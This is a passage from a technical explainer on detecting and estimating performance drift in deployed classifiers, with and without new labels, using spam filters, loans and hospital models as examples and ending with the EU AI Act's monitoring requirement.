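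Engineers therefore combine drift tests with direct checks of the data, such as the share of missing values, the format of each field and the time of the last update. These checks often point to the faulty table or column, and they raise fewer questions about statistical significance. But somebody still has to investigate each alarm. A company that tests 20 features daily at an uncorrected 5% threshold would get about 30 false alarms a month, and Shankar and colleagues list muting alerts among the bad habits they found.

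## Estimating accuracy without labels

Even a correct drift alarm doesn't measure the classifier's error rate. Another group of methods uses the classifier's own outputs to estimate the error rate on new mail, or to raise an alarm only when that rate has probably risen. Because these methods use no new labels, each needs an assumption about the drift, as the identifiability result of Garg and colleagues implies. All of them miss a concept shift that doesn't change the inputs, because the classifier's outputs don't change either.

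### Average confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the classifier's confidence in its prediction. If a filter's confidence averages 90% over next month's mail, the obvious estimate of its error rate is 10%. This estimate is right if the filter is calibrated on that mail, meaning, for example, that it is correct on 90% of the emails it classifies with 90% confidence.

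In the earlier A/B example, a filter calibrated on last year's mail is 75% confident about emails from known senders (A) and 87.5% confident about the rest (B). When the share of A falls to 42%, the filter's average confidence is 0.42 × 75% + 0.58 × 87.5%, or 82.25%, so the estimated error rate is 17.75%. This estimate is right under covariate shift, because each confidence still equals the chance of being correct. Under label shift the true error rate is 26%, so the estimate is more than 8 percentage points too low.

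Neural networks are often overconfident even on old data. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. This helps, but the correction may not suit new data. In tests by Garg and colleagues, average confidence on satellite images differed from accuracy by 33.5 percentage points before temperature scaling and 12.8 after it. On photographs of living things from subgroups missing from the training data, the gap was 35.7 points before and 26.1 after.

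A simple variant takes last year's measured error rate and adds the drop in average confidence since then. This corrects for overconfidence if the filter is still overconfident by the same amount.

### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a different use of the same outputs, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out labelled cases from the training distribution.
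2. Choose the threshold at which the share of those cases with lower confidence equals that error rate.
3. Compute the classifier's confidence on each new case.
4. Report the share of new cases below the threshold as the new error rate.

Suppose the filter misclassified two of ten held-out emails last year. A threshold of 75% puts two of those ten below it.

| Emails | Confidence (%) | Below 75% |
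|---|---|---|
| Last year | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 | 2 |
| Next month | 99, 96, 94, 91, 88, 82, 74, 71, 65, 55 | 4 |

ATC estimates next month's error rate at 40%. Average confidence gives 18.5%, which is lower than last year's measured 20% even though the filter's average confidence has fallen from 86.7% to 81.5%. Adding that fall to last year's error gives 25.2%. Ten cases are far too few in practice, since a threshold of 70.5% would also have fitted last year's emails and would change ATC's estimate from 40% to 20%.

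The two emails below the threshold need not be the two that the filter got wrong, since it may have been wrong about the email at 90% and right about the one at 60%. ATC assumes that after the drift, as before it, there are as many mistakes above the threshold as correct predictions below it.

Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the estimated error rate still matches the true one after the data changes. Suppose an email filter uses two cues. A reliable cue gives each email between 0 and 10 points towards its true class, with all values equally common. An unreliable cue adds 4 points towards the true class for 90% of emails and towards the wrong class for the other 10%. The filter picks the class with more points, and its confidence depends on the margin. When the unreliable cue is wrong, the filter misclassifies the emails whose reliable cue is worth less than 4 points. This happens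 for 40% of that group, so the overall error rate is 4%. The matching threshold is a margin of 2 points, because the only emails below it are the 40% of the same group whose reliable cue is worth between 2 and 6 points. If the unreliable cue becomes wrong for half of all emails, the true error rate and the estimate both rise to 20%.

The balance fails if the reliable cue also weakens to at most 5 points. The filter then gets 80% of the misled emails wrong, but only 60% of them fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 40%.

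The ATC paper's abstract describes the method as two to four times more accurate than earlier ones. These include average confidence, a variant based on the drop in average confidence, reweighting by confidence, and the disagreement between two copies of the model. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| Shift | Best earlier method | ATC |
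|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificially altered photographs | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The improvement in these rows ranges from 1.3 to about seven times, so "two to four" is only a rough summary. ATC did worst on new subgroups, such as when a classifier learns to recognise dogs from some breeds and is then tested on other breeds. A company can't use an estimate that is typically off by 11 points to detect a 3-point rise in the error rate.

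### Accuracy on the line

A developer who has trained many models can also look for a pattern across them. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from random forests to large neural networks, on old and new data. On many shifts, the models' accuracies lay almost exactly on a straight line after rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

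Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%.

On CIFAR-10.1, one of the rebuilt test sets described earlier, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a = 0.84 and b = −0.22 for neural networks. A network that is right on 95% of the old photographs should then be right on about 88% of the new ones, and a network that is right on 80% of the old should be right on about 69% of the new. Models stayed on such lines even when longer training, more data from the old distribution or different settings changed their accuracy.

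Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves around opposite centres. A linear classifier's accuracy is Φ(s), where s is the distance from each centre to the decision boundary divided by the spread of the inputs. If drift multiplies the distance by α and the spread by γ, s becomes (α/γ)·s for every classifier, so plotting the new values of s against the old ones gives a line with slope α/γ. The centres may also move in a random direction, but with many features this hardly matters, because a random direction is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary. An adversary who knows the classifier, such as a spammer, can instead move the centres straight towards the boundary, and the values may then no longer fall on a line.

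The paper also reports exceptions that involve no adversary. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy. The figure rose to 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, which fits their theory.

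### Agreement between models

Fitting the line directly requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found a way around this for neural networks. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs on which they make the same prediction, and a developer can count it without labels. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and height. Their method, ALine, uses this as follows:

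1. Run several networks on the old and new inputs, and compute the agreement of every pair on each.
2. Rescale the agreements with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line to them, which gives a and b.
3. Insert the old accuracy of the deployed network into the formula to get its new accuracy.

Suppose one pair of spam filters agrees on 84.1% of last year's mail and 69.1% of next month's, and another pair agrees on 97.7% and 90.3%. The rescaled values are 1 and 0.5 for the first pair and 2 and 1.3 for the second, so the slope a is 0.8 and the intercept b is −0.3. A filter that was right on 95% of last year's mail should be right on about 84.5% of next month's.

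A refined version also uses the deployed network's own agreements with the others. The table compares its average error with ATC's, in percentage points. The second column gives the share of variation in the agreements that the line explains.

| New data | Fit of the agreement line | ALine | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 99.7% | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 99.6% | 3.93 | 4.35 |
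| ImageNet, newly collected | 99.3% | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| Satellite images | 99.5% | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 42.4% | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 22.6% | 5.47 | 11.93 |

A developer can tell from a poor fit, before any labels arrive, that the estimate is unreliable, whereas ATC has no such check. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Baek and colleagues describe ALine's error as at most 2 points wherever the agreements follow a line, yet in their results it was almost 4 points on CIFAR-10.2. The agreement line there was significantly steeper than the accuracy line, with a slope of 0.84 compared with 0.77.

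The method can use copies of a single network instead of dozens of separately trained ones. Copies saved every five passes through the training data gave an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1. The method requires neural networks, because the two lines did not match for random forests, logistic regression and other types of model. It also assumes that the networks' mistakes on new inputs make them disagree. If a new scam fools every filter in the same way, they still agree and the accuracy estimate is too high.

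### When higher accuracy on old data means lower accuracy on new data

On some data, the models with the best accuracy on old cases do worse than others on new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this on Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of ten networks trained by the dataset's creators, using ten random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the old hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

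The pattern vanished when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes. Earlier studies had compared models in much the same way, which would explain why they had not found inverse relationships. Teney's team also found such relationships, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets. One was the Wild-Time task of predicting a paper's research field, where the stopping point with the best accuracy on old papers was not the best for new ones.

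They attribute this to features that help on old data but mislead on new data, such as an image background whose association with the classes has changed. The more a model relies on the background, the better it does on the old images and the worse it does on the new ones.

Errors in the training labels can have the same effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour was weakly related to the label, and weakened that relation in the new data. Accuracy on old and new data rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on the new data fell as accuracy on the old data rose. The same reversal occurred on satellite images, but not if training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong labels. A company that trains spam filters on employees' hurried reports could therefore be wrong to choose the filter with the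 best validation score.

### D3M: an alarm based on disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, do not try to estimate the error rate. Their method, D3M, raises an alarm when it is likely to have risen. Like the critic of Rosenfeld and Garg, it looks for plausible alternatives that disagree with the deployed classifier. It works in three stages:

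1. Training: the developer trains a network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer outputs a bell curve of possible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over these curves gives the network's prediction.
2. Calibration: the program draws a sample of held-out inputs, generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the bell curves, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's own predictions. It repeats this 1,000 times.
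3. Deployment: the program computes the same maximum for an equally large sample of new inputs. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

Without drift, about 10% of samples should cause a false alarm. The stored percentile replaces the training data, so a hospital can run the monitor without keeping old patients' records.

In practice, D3M is close to a test of average confidence. It draws each alternative prediction at random from the sampled class probabilities. At the setting used in all but one of the experiments, the chance that this draw differs from the network's prediction is one minus the network's confidence. If the network is 90% confident about each of 50 emails, an alternative set disagrees on five on average, and the most that any of 5,000 sets disagrees on is typically about 14. If confidence drops to 80%, that maximum rises to about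 21. A scam that the filter lets through with high confidence would not raise an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three benchmarks where classifiers are known to do worse after the shift. The heart-disease data cover patients at new hospitals. The table gives the share of samples that caused an alarm, averaged over ten runs. Detectron is an earlier method that retrains classifiers to disagree on the new data.

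| New data | D3M, 10 cases | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% | 83% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The results varied a lot between runs. For heart disease with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues reported only runs with false-alarm rates below 10%, discarding the others and repeating the experiment until they had ten that qualified. A developer can screen for false alarms in the same way, since this needs only held-out data from the old distribution. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate, and a developer can't choose settings that way for a drift that hasn't happened yet.

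Every shift in the table is harmful, so a detector that reacted to any change could score just as well. The fourth test also covers harmless drift. It uses records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records lost little or no performance on half-yearly data from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms at a 5% level, fewer than the other methods tested. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the change. The paper presents these hospital results as charts, without exact rates.

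### What the proof behind D3M assumes

The paper's proof covers an idealised version of D3M with two classes. This version searches all the classifiers that fit the old data well for the one that disagrees most with the deployed classifier, whereas D3M itself samples predictions. The proof assumes covariate shift with a single labelling rule that is correct before and after the drift. A shift counts as "deteriorating" if some classifier that fits the old data disagrees with the deployed one more often on new inputs than on old ones.

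Even then, detection can fail. The idealised version compares the highest disagreement on new data with the highest on old data, and different classifiers may produce these two maximums. If the maximum on new data is no higher, the proven detection rate is only on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many cases the developer collects. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this is less likely when the deployed classifier is more accurate, because fewer alternative classifiers then fit the old data while disagreeing with the deployed one on that data.

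The paper proves that a deteriorating shift raises the error rate, but only under a condition that no real shift can meet. The rise in disagreement must be at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, plus a further term, yet the probability of any event, including disagreement between two classifiers, can change by at most that distance. The proof therefore supports D3M only as an alarm for possible errors, and the evidence that its alarms indicate actual errors comes from the experiments.

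### Repeating the drift on old labelled data

Counterfactual model testing, which Leest and colleagues proposed in 2026, starts from the observed change in the data. The developer applies the same change to old cases whose labels she has, then runs the model on them and counts its errors. The method treats real changes in the population and faults in the data pipeline separately:

1. Use the pipeline's own records to find what has changed, such as the share of database lookups that failed.
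2. Apply the same fault to a random selection of the old labelled cases, at the rate seen in the new data.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new ones on the features that the fault did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compute its weighted error rate.

Suppose a software fault strips the links from a random 30% of new emails, so that the earlier filter, which blocks emails with more than five links, lets all of these through. With last year's mix of mail, the filter's error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 48%, or 17.9%, and repairing the fault would lower it by 12.9 points. If borderline emails have also risen from 10% to 40% of the mail, as in the earlier table, the error rate is 22.6% with the fault and 14.0% without it, so the repair would lower it by only 8.6 points. A test that ignored this change in the mix of mail would overstate the benefit of the repair.

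Reweighting alone gives inaccurate estimates when the drift comes from a data fault. In the music-streaming example, it estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 after a real drop in listening. After the database fault, which recorded active customers as inactive, its estimate was off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09.

Across 12 public datasets with simulated missing values, the combined method misjudged F1 by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.040 for reweighting and 0.048 for assuming no change. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change was more accurate, with an error of 0.029 compared with 0.034 for the combined method. Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and, in these tests, gave the method full information about them. When four faults occurred together and the method had information about only some of them, its estimates were less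 accurate.

The method can also help engineers decide which fault to repair first. In a simulation of 12 weeks of customer data, a failed lookup affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, correcting a change in currency units offered by far the largest gain.

Counterfactual testing assumes that the pipeline's records show the faults, and that customers who match on the unaffected features still behave as they did before. The second assumption seems to have failed in week 8 of the simulation. The share of customers who left nearly doubled from the week before, and the model's performance dropped sharply even without the simulated faults, but the estimate did not show the drop. Labels in this example take 37 days to arrive, so a company relying on the estimate would not have learned of the problem for more than a month.

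## Monitoring with labels: how many are needed and how soon

Estimating a classifier's error without labels requires an assumption about the drift. A random sample of this month's emails, correctly labelled, removes the need for that assumption. It serves as a test set for this month's mail, with the same guarantee as the test set the developer used before deployment. But someone has to label the emails, and collecting enough labels takes time.

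### How many labels a single test takes

Suppose the filter's error rate was 5% last year and the developer wants to know whether it has risen to 8%. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate is now 8%. With p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one, the number of random labelled emails she needs is about

n = ((1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

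A standard bell-curve variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. For a rise from 5% to 8%, n is 383. She expects about 19 errors in the sample if nothing has changed and about 31 after the rise. She raises an alarm at 27 or more. At a minute per email, the labelling takes about six and a half hours.

| Change to detect | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| Error rate rises from 5% to 6% | 3,118 |
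| Error rate rises from 5% to 8% | 383 |
| Error rate rises from 5% to 14% | 53 |
| Share of phishing caught falls from 90% to 80% | 69 phishing emails |

The formula treats the old rate as exactly known. If the 5% comes from a test on 2,000 emails, allowing for the error in that measurement raises the number of labels needed from 383 to about 460.

The last row takes the most labelling. If 1% of the mail is phishing, finding 69 phishing emails means labelling about 6,900 random emails, or 115 hours of work. Labelling only the emails that the filter flagged would be much quicker, but it would leave out the phishing that the filter let through.

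A developer needs fewer labels if they choose carefully which emails to label. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses the problem that errors are often too rare for random sampling to be efficient. It proposes sorting cases into groups, sampling some groups more heavily than others, and weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. For example, the filter that counts links misclassifies 32% of borderline emails, which make up a tenth of the mail, and 2% of the rest. The estimate is most precise when 27% of the labels come from the borderline group, and 1,000 labels then give as precise an estimate as about 1,590 random ones. If errors spread to emails without links, as in the earlier example of concept shift, the estimate is still right on average but slightly less precise than one from a random sample.

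### Labels that arrive late

A test that needs 383 labels can't raise an alarm until the last one arrives. At 20 labels a day, collecting them takes 19 days, and if each label arrives two weeks late, the alarm comes 33 days after the error rate rises. In that time, a filter that handles 10,000 emails a day makes about 9,900 extra errors.

Delay can also distort the measurement, because some outcomes become known sooner than others. A bank learns of a default when it happens, but it can't be sure that a borrower will repay until the loan ends. Suppose it grants 1,000 one-year loans, of which 5% will default at times spread evenly over the year. After six months it knows of 25 defaults and no completed repayments, so the default rate among loans with known outcomes is 100%. The bank can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age. For example, it can compare the share of this year's loans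 that defaulted within six months with the same share for last year's loans.

### Labels that never arrive

The classifier's decision can prevent anyone from learning an email's label. If nobody opens blocked emails, the company hears about spam that got through but not about legitimate mail that was blocked. For the filter that counts links, missed spam accounts for 4.1 points of the 5% error rate and blocked legitimate mail for 0.9. If legitimate mail rose from 2% to 20% of emails with more than five links, the error rate would rise to 13.1%, but the company would still hear only about the 4.1% from missed spam.

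More labels of the same kind would not reveal this. An employee has to check a random sample of the blocked mail, say 1%, and count each mistake found there 100 times. A bank can similarly lend to a few applicants it would normally reject. In the earlier example, it rejected 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 30% of those 300 would have defaulted. Lending to a random 5% of the rejected applicants means 15 extra loans and four or five extra defaults. A hospital can't do the same for sepsis alarms, because it would have to withhold treatment from patients at random.

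*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) replaces the missing labels with an assumption that similar applicants have similar chances of default. Suppose the chance can differ by at most 10 percentage points per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If an accepted applicant has an 8% chance of default, a rejected one at a distance of 0.5 has a chance between 3% and 13%. The range widens if the deployed model affects defaults, for instance through the interest rates it sets, and has changed since the accepted applicant took out the loan. The bank can't check whether the assumed 10-point limit holds for rejected applicants, because it has no labels for them.

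### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

As with tests of the inputs, false alarms add up when a developer repeats a test. If she runs the 383-email test every month on fresh samples, she has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift. If she instead applies an ordinary 5% test to one growing sample after every new label and never stops, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

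A version of the Bonferroni correction works for an unlimited number of checks. It gives check number i a share of 6/(π²i²) of the permitted 5%, and these shares never add up to more than one. The twelfth check then has a level of only 0.02%, so the evidence for drift has to be much stronger. This is more cautious than necessary because it doesn't account for successive checks using mostly the same emails.

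### Control charts and stream detectors

Factories have long faced the same problem when they sample products for defects. The control chart that Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s raises an alarm when a batch's defect rate is more than three standard deviations above normal. With 100 labelled emails a day and a normal error rate of 5%, the limit is 11.5%, so 12 or more errors in a day trigger an alarm. Without drift, there is a false alarm about once every 234 days. If the error rate rises to 8%, the chart takes about 10 days on average to raise an alarm.

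The Shewhart chart is slow because it treats each day separately. A cumulative sum chart, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, combines evidence across days. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, its score goes up by 0.94 for each error and down by 0.06 for each correct classification, but never below zero. The developer sets the alarm threshold according to how rare false alarms should be. If they are as rare as on the Shewhart chart, a standard approximation gives a detection time of about 5 days.

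Researchers who study data streams developed detectors that don't require a known normal error rate. The drift detection method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the error rate p over the n labelled cases so far and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values p_min and s_min from when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3·s_min. The developer can then retrain on the cases collected since the warning.

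DDM reacts more slowly the longer the classifier has worked well, because it averages new errors with all the earlier correct predictions. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% after 2,000 labelled emails, DDM needs about 1,050 more to declare drift, compared with about 2,300 more if the rise comes after 20,000.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), from a 2007 paper by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà, avoids this by discarding old cases. It tries every way of splitting its window of cases into an older and a newer part, of sizes n₀ and n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than

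√(ln(4n/δ)·(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)/2), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it drops the older part. The rule resembles the window choice of Mazzetto and Upfal, and it is similarly cautious. With δ at 5%, separating error rates of 5% and 8% takes about 16,400 labelled emails at each rate. A version that uses the measured variance instead of the worst case needs about 4,500. The proof limits the chance of a false alarm at each step to δ, so false alarms can still accumulate over a long stream.

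### Bounds that hold at every moment

The developer can check after every label and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 5%. She starts with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiplies it by 1.6 each time the filter errs and by 0.968 each time it is right. These factors are 8%/5% and 92%/95%, chosen to detect a rise in the error rate to 8%.

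If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968, or about 1, so the game is fair. At lower error rates she loses on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance that the stake in such a game ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however often she checks.

If the error rate has risen to 8%, the stake reaches 20 after about 370 labels on average, close to the 383 that the fixed test requires. If the rate has risen to 14%, she can stop after about 80 labels. The fixed test would still have used all 383, because she had to choose the number beforehand.

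A confidence sequence applies this to every possible error rate. After each label, it gives an interval of the rates that such bets have not yet ruled out. With 95% probability, the true rate lies inside all of these intervals, not just one chosen in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to raise an alarm only for harmful drift. They compute an upper limit on the old error rate from the original test set and a lower limit on the error rate in use, which they update as labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

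lower limit in use > upper limit on old error + tolerance

If the drift is harmless, an alarm can occur only if one of the two limits is wrong. Giving each limit a 2.5% chance of failing keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. Labels may arrive late or in batches, and the distribution may keep changing. In that case the lower limit applies to the average error rate since deployment, which responds slowly to late changes.

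The rule can miss moderate drift when the original test set is small. With 100 errors in 2,000 test emails, the upper limit on the original error rate is 6.0%, so with a tolerance of 2 points, the lower limit on the new error rate has to exceed 8.0% to cause an alarm. A new error rate of 7.5% is probably harmful, since it is 2.5 points above the measured rate, but it would almost never cause an alarm, however many new emails the company labelled. With a test set of 20,000 emails and the same measured error rate, the lower limit would only have to exceed 7.3%.

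They tested the method on handwritten digits with simulated image faults, feeding a network batches of 50 images and tolerating a 10-point rise in error. Of the faults they show, only shifting the digit sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks the least serious to a person. On photographs with three levels of added fog, they monitored how often sets of predicted classes left out the true class. Only the thickest fog consistently raised that rate by more than the tolerated 5 points.

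They also tried conformal test martingales, which measure evidence against the assumption that the data are i.i.d. These reliably detected only sudden changes, and they responded in much the same way to slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless. The evidence for a change can also fade over time as the new distribution comes to count as normal.

To detect a change that comes late, the developer can start a new test at every label and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has at most a δ chance of ever raising a false alarm, false alarms are at least 1/δ labels apart on average, or 10,000 labels if δ is 0.01%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) compares an interval built forward from the start with others built backward from the latest case. When this method is used to detect harmful drift, the expected delay is shorter the more the error has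 risen.

For models that predict risks, a rise in the number of bad outcomes may matter less than a change in who has them. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors the calibration slope of loan models by taking the number of defaults each month as given and considering only which loans defaulted. Suppose one loan has a predicted risk of 10% and another 1%, and exactly one of them defaults. The model implies odds of 11 to 1 that it was the first. A recession that doubles the odds of default for both loans leaves this ratio unchanged, so it doesn't cause an alarm. A bank would still need a separate check on the overall level of defaults, since doubled defaults are costly even if the model ranks borrowers correctly.

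### Provisional labels from another model

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of human labels by adding provisional ones from a second model, the judge. Their method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, combines three error rates in each round:

estimate = η·(provisional error, unlabelled cases) + true error, labelled cases − η·(provisional error, labelled cases)

The provisional error is the error rate the filter would have if the judge's labels were correct. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the provisional error is 7% on 10,000 new emails. On 200 emails that employees have also labelled, the provisional error is 6% but the true error is 8%. The judge's labels understate the error by 2 points there, so the estimate for all the mail is 7% plus 2 points, or 9%.

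A bad judge can make this estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the human labels correct for the judge's mistakes. The table shows how many human labels, combined with a judge, give the same precision as 1,000 human labels alone. It assumes two classes, a filter that errs on 8% of the mail, unlimited unlabelled mail, and a judge whose mistakes are independent of the filter's.

| Judge's own error rate | Labels needed with η = 1 | Labels needed with the best η |
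|---|---|---|
| 2% | 268 | 224 |
| 8% | 1,026 | 586 |
| 20% | 2,334 | 858 |

A judge as accurate as the filter saves 41% of the labels here. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, cite a general result by Dorner and co-authors that this kind of correction saves at most half of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit applies to anyone monitoring the strongest available model, because no better judge exists.

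Zhang and colleagues set η from recent data and calculate a lower limit for the estimate that is valid at every moment. Their false-alarm guarantee requires no assumption about the judge. In their experiments, each step brought one true label and 15 unlabelled cases. The figures show the approximate step at which each method raised an alarm.

| Monitored model | Judge | Alarm with judge | Alarm with true labels only |
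|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, photographs with growing noise | Larger image classifier | 760 | 800 |
| The same, scored on its stated confidence | The classifier itself | 760 | 790 |
| Small language model answering questions | Another language model | 500 | 530 |

The judge therefore saved 30 to 40 true labels, or 4% to 6% of the total. Part of that total was unavoidable, because the average error did not exceed the tolerance until step 600 in the first test and step 280 in the third. The delay after those points fell from 200 steps to 160 in the first test and from 250 to 220 in the third. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm during the first test.

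The third test monitored Qwen2-VL-2B as it answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and everyday situations. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger related model had answered wrongly. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and at step 509 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Fixing η at 1 delayed these alarms to steps 461 and 528, which made the weaker judge almost useless.

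Another experiment monitored a simulated radio receiver, whose decoding gets worse as the direction of the signal changes. The transmitter regularly sends symbols that the receiver already knows, and these served as true labels. The alarm again came earlier on average than with true labels alone.

The savings are smaller than the table of judges might suggest, partly because the combined estimate can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The lower limit has to account for these more extreme values, which cancels some of the gain in precision. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, far more than most companies would accept, and reducing that chance would delay all the alarms.

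*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that includes a monitor of this kind. The monitor takes batches, such as a week's traffic, each with a few human labels and many provisional ones. Its guarantee is approximate and holds only if every batch has enough human labels for the batch average to follow a bell curve, so it would not cover a stream with one label per step.

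### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to rule out a broken data feed or a change in how employees label emails, since either can raise the measured error even if the emails have not changed.

If the inputs are sound, recalibration may be enough. Suppose a hospital model's average predicted risk of kidney injury is 7.7% and the true rate has fallen to 6.2%, as in the study of veterans' hospitals. Multiplying every patient's odds by 0.79 roughly corrects the average, and a predicted risk of 10% becomes 8.1%. Recalibrating this way requires only one new number, so it takes far fewer labels than retraining, but it can't repair a model that has begun to misrank patients. In 2019 Sharon Davis and co-authors proposed a test that compares several updates, from no change to complete retraining, and selects the simplest one that is not significantly less accurate than the others.

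Retraining is necessary when the link between inputs and labels has changed. Before replacing the filter, the developer should compare the old and new versions on current mail, and she needs labels only for the emails on which they disagree. If they disagree on 4% of 10,000 emails, labeling those 400 is enough to find the exact difference between their error rates on all 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues use the same shortcut for updates to language models. Their method picks one question at a time for a person to label and stops when it can classify the update as better, worse or about the same. The chance of a wrong decision stays below a chosen level no matter when the method stops. In their tests, it needed fewer labels than every alternative, including the standard approach of mostly labelling questions on which the judge is unsure. The standard approach can work poorly when the judge is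 very confident. Rarely chosen questions get large weights, so a single surprising label could change the estimate greatly, and the test has to bet cautiously even if no such label appears. In one comparison, the standard approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

A company should withdraw the classifier if it now does worse than the alternative, which may be a simpler rule, an older version or a person. The company should choose that alternative and the error rate that triggers the switch before deployment, so that it doesn't have to argue about them while errors accumulate.

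### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Which policy is cheaper depends on how the error grows. Suppose it rises by half a percentage point a month after each retraining, the filter handles 100,000 emails a month, each error costs 10 cents and each retraining costs $2,500. Retraining every T months then costs an average of 2,500/T + 25T dollars a month, including the cost of the extra errors. This is lowest when T is 10, and because the error grows steadily, the filter can be retrained every 10 months without an alarm.

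If the error instead jumps by 3 points at an unpredictable time, the ten-month schedule leaves the increase uncorrected for five months on average. Labelling 20 emails a day would reveal it in about three weeks. But at a minute per email and $25 an hour, the labels cost $250 every month, while the extra errors cost $300 a month only after a jump. Monitoring is worth that price if jumps are frequent or errors are expensive, as they are in a hospital.

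The studies of ageing models described earlier do not show whether scheduled or triggered retraining is better, because none compares the two at equal cost. They found both gradual and abrupt declines, and newer training data did not always help. A sensible compromise is to retrain at an interval that suits the usual rate of decline and to keep labelling a small random sample of cases to detect abrupt declines.

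### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but not ordinary spam filters. Under Article 72, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. According to Recital 155, monitoring is meant to help providers learn from experience and correct problems in time. The recital also mentions systems that continue to learn after release. Article 72 sets no error tolerance, number of labels or testing interval.

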